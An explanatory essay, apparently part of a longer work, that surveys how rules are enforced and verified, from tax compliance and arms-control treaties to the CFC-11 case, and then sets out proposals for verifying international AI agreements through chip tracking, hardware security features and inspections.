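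These are people's own reports of how well they behave. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that such correlations don't show that fair treatment causes compliance, since law-abiding people may have better experiences with the police. Weisburd and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial at 120 high-crime locations in three American cities, where some officers first took a 40-hour course in treating people fairly. Crime fell by 14% relative to the other locations. However, residents did not rate the police as noticeably more legitimate, so fair treatment seems to have reduced crime, but not in the way Tyler's theory predicts.

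Margaret Levi, a political scientist, gave enforcement a larger role in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She called most tax payment "quasi-voluntary compliance" because people choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. In her account, people are willing to pay if they think the government will deliver what it promised and other people are paying too. Coercion reassures willing taxpayers that others aren't taking advantage of them.

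Experiments suggest that many people think this way. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would contribute to a common fund for each amount others might give. About half gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever others gave.

Suppose that 20% of a town always pay their taxes, 50% pay if they expect at least half of the town to pay, and 30% pay only if somebody makes them. If people start out expecting few others to pay, only the first 20% pay. Now the town hires enough auditors to make the last 30% pay. Half the town is then paying, so the other half joins in, and everyone pays. The auditors changed the behaviour of 80% of the town, although they had to deter only 30%.

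An optimistic town could get by without auditors for a while, because the 20% and the 50% together make up a majority. But most of the conditional contributors in the experiment gave somewhat less than they expected from others. If people do this every year, each year's shortfall lowers expectations for the next. Levi's theory therefore explains how modest monitoring can support a lot of compliance, but gives little reason to think that compliance would last without monitoring.

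### Law as a signal of what to punish

In *What Is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast extended the argument by asking whether law could work if only ordinary people enforced it. Suppose a seller can gain 100 by cheating one of two regular customers, and each customer's future business is worth 60. If only the victim stops buying, the seller loses 60 and comes out ahead. If both stop, the seller loses 120, so cheating doesn't pay. But the other customer will stop only if they agree that the victim was cheated, and people often disagree about late deliveries or poor quality.

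They need a public source that defines for both customers which acts count as cheating. In the model, customers are willing to join a boycott if they expect others to join and if the public rules protect their interests well enough to be worth preserving. The rules must therefore be clear, stable, general and public. Legal philosophers have long admired these qualities as part of the rule of law, and Hadfield and Weingast derive them from what dispersed people need to punish the same acts. Among the Turkana, the age-mates can agree on which acts to punish by discussing each case, because their group is small enough to meet.

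Medieval Iceland came close to such a system. From about 930 to 1262 it had courts and a lawspeaker, who recited the law at the yearly assembly, but no king or police. Victims and their allies had to bring offenders to court and carry out the judgments themselves. This worked for offences that a victim would notice, but it was less suitable for a tax. When Iceland introduced a tithe in the 1090s, property owners had to value what they owned and swear that the value was correct, so compliance depended heavily on conscience and the fear of God. Iceland had no state to monitor them, but its law book still had each district choose five landowners to oversee the oaths, share out the tithe and prosecute offenders.

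### Rules against harmless berries

A law can coordinate punishment only if people know whether others will act on it. They have few chances to learn this from important rules, because serious breaches are rare. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) suggested that pointless rules might help. If a community polices what people wear to a funeral, members can see every week that it enforces its rules. In their simulation, groups with enough of these undemanding "silly rules" coped better when members lost confidence in enforcement.

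In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea with artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Eight agents at a time gathered berries on a grid, earning 4 points for each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. Eating it had no effect for 100 steps, after which every berry the agent ate was worth only 1 point. On their own, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the damage came too long after they ate it.

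In other runs, when an agent ate the poisonous berry, the others saw it change colour. Any agent could zap another, which lost the zapper 20 points and the target 35, but an agent that zapped a marked offender also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The agents learned to punish accurately before they learned to avoid the forbidden berry. Köster and colleagues then added a rule against a harmless berry. With two rules to practise on, the agents learned to avoid poison better, and once they had learned to punish accurately, they did not go back to zapping agents that had broken no rule. The group also earned more in total, though only in the middle stages of learning, because punishing agents for eating harmless berries is wasteful.

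The result supports the idea that practice at enforcing one rule can help with another, but it doesn't show that groups can do without monitoring, because the program automatically marked every offender, much as the software did in the punishment-fund experiments. The 15-point profit also removed the second-order free-rider problem. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the rules themselves, so the simulation does not show how a group would agree on them.

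### How much monitoring this saves

Norms reduce the monitoring a group needs, but by different amounts for different breaches. Suppose that victims in the town of 10,000 always complain, and the town can investigate 250 complaints a year. If every resident cheats someone once a year, each has a 2.5% chance of being investigated. If conscience, religion or respect for the law holds back all but 1,000 of them, the same investigators give each remaining cheat a 25% chance of getting caught, which is enough to deter them if the penalty is four times the gain. Without that restraint, the town would need ten times as many investigators to reach 25%.

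This saving disappears when breaches have no obvious victim and officials have to find them by random audit. An audit of 2.5% of the town catches 2.5% of the cheats, so honest neighbours reduce the total damage but don't make the remaining cheats easier to find. The town can still tolerate them, since a tax system survives if a few people never pay.

Society may be unable to tolerate even occasional violations of rules about advanced AI, if a single company or state could do great harm by breaking one. Safety would then depend on the least scrupulous developer rather than the average one. Some of a company's staff would refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in a breach, or would report it. But competition discourages restraint, because a company that holds back can lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. A company might build restraint into its products, for example by training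 AI systems to follow the law, but outsiders would still need a way to check that it had.

Levi's account carries over better, since a company or government may be willing to accept a limit if its rivals accept it too. With few participants, however, that willingness is fragile. Suppose each of four companies will comply only if it is at least 90% sure that the other three are complying. If a company thinks each rival is 95% likely to comply, and treats their decisions as independent, it puts the chance that all three comply at about 86%, so it does not comply. It would need to be nearly 97% sure of each one. General trust and some visible audits may be enough to keep a town's taxpayers willing to pay, but a company in this position needs fairly reliable evidence about each individual rival.

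Shared rules would help such companies and governments in the way Hadfield and Weingast describe. If everyone agrees in advance what counts as a breach, customers, insurers and allied governments can respond together instead of arguing about whether an act was a breach. But they can respond only after somebody discovers it.

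## Rules between states, which have no enforcer above them

A government that breaks a treaty usually faces no police force or court that can make it obey. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members has a veto, so it can't act against them or, usually, against their allies. Any penalty usually has to come from the other governments that signed the treaty. An embargo costs the country that imposes it, while every other party shares the benefit, so these governments face the second-order free-rider problem much as villagers do.

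### Do treaties need penalties?

Governments nevertheless seem to keep most of their treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives three reasons to expect this. No government has to sign a treaty, so the terms usually suit those that do. Afterwards officials follow the rules out of routine, because they have little time to keep reweighing the pros and cons. They also generally accept that they ought to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes treat general compliance as a working assumption and doubt that anyone could measure it. They ask how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

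In their view, governments seldom break treaties deliberately. Sometimes the text is ambiguous. The 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences allowed certain radars only on the "periphery" of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. Sometimes a government lacks the capacity to do what it promised. To cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, it has to change how power companies and drivers behave, and new regulations can take years to have an effect. Clearer rules and technical help would reduce such breaches more than punishment would.

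Chayes and Chayes see little use for sanctions but want monitoring. They argue that a state gains less from cheating if others are likely to find out, whether or not anyone punishes it. A secret weapons programme, for example, is worth less once rivals know about it and can respond.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance looks high because most treaties require little. They compare governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

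In their model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. The larger the cut, the more either country gains by raising its tariff again while the other keeps its word. If the agreed cut is 5%, the threat of suspending the agreement for two periods is enough to deter cheating. Even the threat of ending it permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Some evidence supports this pattern. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%. In trade, enforcement became stronger as agreements became deeper. Under the old rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, retaliation can go ahead unless every member objects. Across a set of environmental treaties, the correlation between depth and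 the extent of enforcement is 0.74.

The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is an awkward exception, because it required both sides to act very differently than they otherwise would have, yet set no penalties. Downs and colleagues discount it because the Soviet political system soon disappeared, but that happened four years after the signing. However, each side could have responded to a breach by building missiles again.

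The excuses Chayes and Chayes describe don't always explain noncompliance either. Parties to the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution never disagreed about what it meant and had enough time to comply, and those with more capable governments complied no better. Downs and colleagues are right that a high rate of compliance can't show that penalties are unnecessary. But we can't tell from their argument how many deep treaties would fail without penalties, because a treaty nobody signs has no compliance record.

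### Exclusion as a penalty

Penalties between states need not involve force. In *Outcasting* (2011), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro describe enforcement by denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation. A medieval Icelandic court could declare a man an outlaw although it had no officers to seize him. The WTO has no officers either, but it can authorise an injured member to raise tariffs against the offender.

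Outcasting requires a benefit that others can withhold. Nobody can exclude one country from the protection of the ozone layer, so the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that damage the layer, bars its parties from trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A ban on a weapon is harder to enforce by outcasting, because expelling a state from the treaty frees it to build the weapon.

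Outcasting also doesn't uncover breaches. WTO members seldom need help finding them, because exporters notice a new tariff as soon as they have to pay it, but a secret weapons factory may have no such witnesses.

### When inspection is itself a threat

A government that wants to prove it isn't building weapons could let foreign inspectors go wherever they like. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a model to explain why governments seldom agree to this.

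In the model, state A fears that state B will arm. In each period, A offers B a share of what they are disputing, and B accepts or fights. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the investment fails, A discovers the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors. If it succeeds, A finds out at once and has to concede more.

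Under an arms control deal, A offers B better terms in exchange for not arming, and withdraws them if it learns that B has cheated. B keeps the deal if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × R ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

R is the most that A can offer B for complying, G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under A's punishment, and δ is the discount factor from the repeated games. The term in brackets is the chance that B loses its reward after cheating, either because A catches B or because the new weapons become known.

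Suppose that R is 20, G is 100, k is 1, and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. A must be able to detect at least 39% of B's failed attempts if B has a 10% chance of succeeding per period, and at least 94% if B has a 20% chance. A state that could arm quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, B would accept as many of them as necessary, because the deal leaves it better off. Coe and Vaynman prove that in this case a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. The deal must therefore also satisfy

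1 + δ × W(τ) − k + δ × [λ × B₁ + (1 − λ) × B₀] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ).

W(τ) is what A can expect from attacking or from an arms race, after seeing the inspection results. B₁ is what B can expect once it has new weapons, and B₀ is what it can expect with neither new weapons nor a deal. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute over all future periods. If the two states could together get more than that value by abandoning the deal, no division of the benefits would keep both in it.

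Since W rises with τ, the second condition sets an upper limit on monitoring. If that limit is 60%, the two states can make a deal when A needs to detect 39% of attempts, but not when it needs to detect 94%. In the second case, they would arm or fight even though both would prefer the deal.

British cabinet papers from between the world wars show this fear. The navy opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. Ministers worried that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The discussions were private, so the fear was probably not just an excuse for refusing inspection.

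The great powers were able to limit battleships, in treaties of 1922 and 1930, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. Coe and Vaynman count these treaties as a success for monitoring without inspectors, but Downs and colleagues point out that the parties cheated on ship size. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20% larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic political reasons, did little about those it knew of or suspected. The treaties still restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s.

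Better-designed inspections can also make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to look for intermediate-range missiles. American officials then realised they couldn't accept this themselves, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. For the 1987 treaty the two sides settled on narrower inspections. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on a similar idea.

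*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes that small satellites and AI could improve monitoring, but the same information may give a rival a military advantage. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that this trade-off is more severe for countries with relatively small forces. An inspector who has located ten of such a country's missiles may have located all of them.

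### Weapons that resemble ordinary industry

Civilian uses of a technology affect both sides of this trade-off, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). If a weapon is hard to distinguish from civilian equipment, inspectors have to look more closely. If armies and companies use the technology for many purposes, a close look also reveals more of their other secrets.

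Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, dividing some into periods, which gave 29 cases. In five cases, the technology was widely used and its military uses were hard to distinguish from civilian ones: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States agreed on a ban only for biotechnology, and that treaty has no inspectors. Military and civilian uses of nuclear plants are also hard to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so a government can open its reactors to inspectors without revealing much about its tanks or aircraft.

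The two researchers made these classifications themselves, knowing which treaties existed. Governments may also never have had much interest in limiting motor vehicles. Still, the comparison helps explain why a country might accept nuclear inspectors and refuse biological ones. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be among the hardest cases, and an article in War on the Rocks applies Coe and Vaynman's warning to AI.

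### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but assigns no one to check compliance. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed around 60,000 people at its height, by common estimates. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat.

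American officials were suspicious but could not prove anything. The best information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later visited Sverdlovsk, mapped where the victims had been, and reported in 1994 that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

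Most countries never seem to have built such weapons, and the treaty's norm may have had some influence on this, though it did not stop the state with the largest programme. Many governments may not have wanted the weapons in the first place, because they are hard to control in battle. Without inspectors, it is also hard to know how many programmes remained hidden.

Without monitoring, governments that complied also could not prove it. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later emigrated, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were still making biological weapons until he toured their former sites in December 1991.

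Governments spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections for the treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk.

### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The political scientist Dai contrasts this system, in which the treaty organisation does its own inspections, with most human rights treaties.

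But until 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked material that governments had declared. They visited Iraq's main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and reported no violation. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. Iraq was like a Danish taxpayer with income that no employer had reported. The IAEA would probably have noticed if declared uranium went missing, but it had very little chance of finding a plant that Iraq had never mentioned.

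After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to accept much more intrusive inspections, which uncovered its secret nuclear weapons programme within months. The IAEA then reformed its ordinary inspections, and inspectors began wiping surfaces and analysing the dust for traces of undeclared work. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which governments declare much more of their nuclear industry and inspectors can visit more places at short notice. More than 140 countries now have such an agreement in force, but joining is voluntary.

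The new methods were soon used in North Korea, where samples indicated in 1992 that the government had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites the following year, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the discrepancy, but other governments found no penalty or reward large enough to make North Korea give up its weapons program.

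In Iraq, by contrast, inspections failed to convince the United States that weapons programmes had stopped. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended all its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it continued to obstruct inspections of presidential palaces and of the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The sanctions stayed in place, and the United States invaded in 2003.

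A government that expects the same punishment whether or not it disarms has little reason to disarm, however severe the punishment. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had posed no threat to Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the war would not have happened. That is hard to know, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and the invasion went ahead even though inspectors who returned in late 2002 had found no revived nuclear programme.

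### Nuclear tests: detection under a treaty not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. Eight of them, including the United States and China, never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification. The treaty's preparatory organisation has nevertheless built most of the planned monitoring network. About 300 stations and laboratories around the world record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gases.

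The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. More than 20 stations recorded even the first, which most estimates put below one kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Much smaller explosions could still go undetected, and the organisation can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

The Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after these tests, using its own powers, but North Korea kept testing. Better detection would not have helped, since North Korea announced the tests. Its government wanted the bomb more than it feared the sanctions, and China, its main trading partner, did not want sanctions severe enough to bring that government down.

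From mid-1998 to the end of 2025, no other country openly tested a nuclear weapon. This is an impressive record for a treaty that isn't in force, and the likelihood of detection probably contributed to it. A government that resumed testing would also invite its rivals to do the same. But the United States and Russia had each already run hundreds of tests and could check their weapons by other means, so for them the ban was probably shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

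### CFC-11: a breach that somebody could correct

The Montreal Protocol required every country to end almost all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. Downs and colleagues had called the original treaty shallow, because most of the early reductions came before ratification. Later amendments made it much deeper by replacing limits with a complete phase-out. Countries reported their own production, and according to those reports, production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had practically ended.

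In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have been. They estimated that emissions since 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, an increase of roughly 25%. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached foam companies in China, and 18 of them admitted using the chemical. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

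The Chinese authorities inspected foam producers and closed illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their level before the increase, and global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes in a year.

The scientists did not need China's permission, because the wind carried the evidence across the border. Their measurements also revealed no military secrets. Satellites can now detect large methane leaks in a similar way. But the scientists took about six years to notice the increase in CFC-11, and they could not trace the rest of it because much of the world was too far from any suitable station.

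This case fits Chayes and Chayes's account well, since companies appear to have broken the rules to save money while their government failed to control them. China also had something to lose, because it had received about $150 million from the treaty's fund to close its CFC factories, and the other parties could have restricted its trade in controlled chemicals. Nobody imposed such a penalty, so we can't tell whether the prospect of one mattered. The measurements gave Chinese officials information they could use against companies under their control. North Korea's leaders had ordered the tests that outsiders detected, so the detection gave them no information they wanted to act on.

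## What outsiders can verify about AI development

Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan detected CFC-11 from Chinese foam factories, but training an AI model releases nothing comparable. Satellite photographs show a data centre's size, and the visible power lines and cooling equipment indicate roughly how many chips it holds. The photographs don't show whether those chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore argues that outside observation is likely to reveal little about compliance with rules on what computers do. A government that wants others to believe it is following such a rule will have to help them check.

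### Why proposals count chips

To build an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms and computing work, or compute. People measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations that chips perform, or in chips and the time they run. Someone can copy an algorithm onto a small drive, and no inspector can show that a copy doesn't exist. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A handful of companies design them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them.

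*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper, considers tracking resources other than chips. Electricity has so many uses that inspectors would have to look into much of the economy, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect.

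Early tax collectors preferred wheat to cassava for much the same reasons. But chips, like the windows England once taxed, are only a rough guide to what the authorities care about. Verifying that a developer stayed under a limit on computing operations doesn't show that its model is harmless, and Baker and colleagues treat the choice of good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. Counting chips can still help enforce rules that aren't about quantities. If a treaty required every powerful model to pass a safety test, inspectors would first need to know which models existed, and they could find out by accounting for the chips.

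### Four claims to check

Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, companies that own or use large amounts of compute would confidentially report which clusters of chips they have and what they ran on them. Inspectors would then check four claims.

Nobody can have broken a rule on AI development on a large scale if four claims are true. The first is that the declared work took place as described, so a company that reports training a particular model on particular data really did so. The second is that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires, such as a passing score on a safety test. The third is that the owners of known data centres declared all the large-scale work done there. The fourth is that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

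A government that wants to cheat only has to get past the weakest of these checks. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration or an unreported run in a known data centre, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The government will then build a hidden one, and the chance of detection, p in the deterrence condition, will be about 20% however good the other checks are. Inspectors in Iraq faced this problem before 1991.

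Known data centres are also hard to check when a country has many chips. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set the threshold for reporting training runs to the government at 10²⁶ FLOP. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it does about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a run of that size needs around 32,000 chips for 90 days. If a country had a million such chips and inspectors could account for only 95% of their use, it could hide the run in the other 5%, which is equivalent to 50,000 chips.

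Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. This exempts universities, small companies and people with powerful computers at home. The scheme would also miss a small group running copies of a dangerous model that someone else trained, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that AI may be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

### Six kinds of evidence

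Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims. One layer relies on security features inside the chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then record what the chip does. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing what the other put in. This could let an inspector test a model without being able to copy it.

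Two more layers use devices outside the chips. Network taps would copy the data that chips send one another, so inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Sensors would measure quantities such as power use, to help inspectors determine whether the chips did any undeclared work. The remaining three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

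Several imperfect layers of verification can be more effective together than any one alone. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. But the three layers that depend on people are not fully independent, because a state that keeps its staff loyal or frightened weakens them all. A large staff makes exposure likely only if people dare to talk. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years, even though it employed tens of thousands of people.

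Governments could still use these layers soonest, because they need no new technology. Some of the chip features also exist already. Nvidia, Huawei and other companies have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK government's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could defeat the current versions. They think states will probably be able to get round both the chip features and the external devices until engineers make substantial progress.

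Current regulation relies heavily on companies' own reports. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), these cannot replace outside oversight. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could already verify an agreement between states to pool resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Rules about AI in weapons would remain hard to verify even then, because armies won't let rivals examine their weapons closely.

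Harack and colleagues reached these conclusions under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that work too. Scher and Thiergart are similarly hopeful about the long run and cautious about the present. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras, but most other methods need years of research.

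The agreement between the three reports is weaker evidence than it looks because they share contributors. Miles Brundage worked on Baker's and Harack's reports, and Aaron Scher worked on Harack's and his own. All three are also forecasts about systems that nobody has used on a large scale against a determined state.

### Chips that the other side made

Inspectors may not trust a security feature in a chip designed by a rival country's company, such as Nvidia for Chinese inspectors or Huawei for American ones. External devices reduce this problem, since both sides can examine a simple device before anyone attaches it to the chips.

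Harack and colleagues favour a design that combines such devices with a data centre that both sides have inspected. The devices record what passes between the chips. The inspected data centre then receives a random sample of the declared work in encrypted form, repeats the calculations and compares the results with the record. Very little information leaves the data centre, such as whether the results matched, which limits what a rival can learn from the inspection.

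Random sampling is good at detecting large violations. If inspectors repeat a random 1% of the work and a developer has falsified 300 pieces of it, the chance that the inspectors pick at least one falsified piece is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With ten falsified pieces, the chance is under 10%. Random audits of this kind, which Sugaya and Wolitzky also favoured, therefore suit a rule about training runs that last for months.

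Comparing the results is hard because two chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. One side may also suspect that the chips in the shared data centre came from the manufacturer with a hidden weakness. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design.

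Engineers have begun to test parts of such systems. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps to check work on a rack of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100s and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. These descriptions come from the builders themselves. A rack also holds only dozens of chips, while a leading developer uses tens of thousands or more.

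The cost will depend heavily on whether existing chips can stay in use. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in data centres. If owners had to replace insecure chips instead, 100,000 new ones at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, excluding the cost of inspectors.

Researchers from China have joined this work. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary. Inspections and interviews would presumably count as oversight, cryptographic evidence as proof, and monitoring equipment in data centres as infrastructure. The paper notes that some mechanisms are much more mature than others, and that finding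 arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong likewise argues for records that reveal tampering and for cryptographic proofs that don't disclose a company's model or data.

### A limit that gets easier to slip under

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold each year, or slightly more than fivefold if it halves every five months.

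If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. If it falls sixfold each year, a little faster than the top of that range, the model would take about 5 × 10²³. Training it in 90 days would require 32,000 H100 chips today, but three years from now it would require about 1,200 in the first case and 150 in the second. Newer, faster chips would reduce the number further. A training run that only a large industrial project could manage today would then be at or below the scale of the "thousands of chips" that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor.

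These rates may exaggerate how quickly a small project catches up. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods that save a lot of compute in large models but little in small ones. A single yearly rate can therefore mislead a government that is setting a limit.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but then they would have to inspect many more sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can permanently stop people from using a given amount of compute or reaching a given level of ability. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become widespread. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip manufacturing, at considerable cost.

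A limit on training can also miss improvements that happen afterwards. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that some models gain abilities when they compute for longer before answering, which requires no new training run. Daley still considers training compute reasonable to monitor in the near term, because a big run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Inspectors need to find that evidence early, because they can no longer prevent the breach once the developer has trained the model and copied it.

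Large training runs may also become less visible if developers split them across many sites. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, using machines on three continents. By a standard rule of thumb, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. The run was far from the most advanced of its day, but it showed that developers can train a model of this size without putting all the chips in one building.

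Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking a treaty would have more reason to spread its training across multiple sites than a company has today, so they suggest that inspectors may need to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. They also propose limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full update stored at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes, while an answer to a customer may be only a few kilobytes. A group of 128 chips with a slow outside connection could therefore serve customers but would be little use for a large training run. This limit will become less effective as developers learn to train with less communication.

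### Keeping track of the chips

All of this requires inspectors to know where the chips are, and governments have already lost track of many. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If 140,000 H100s worked together, they could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Although the United States had restricted these exports since 2022, outsiders still couldn't estimate the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten.

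A chip could help to report its own location by answering a signal from a server whose position is known. The server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A late reply can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software to locate its chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips.

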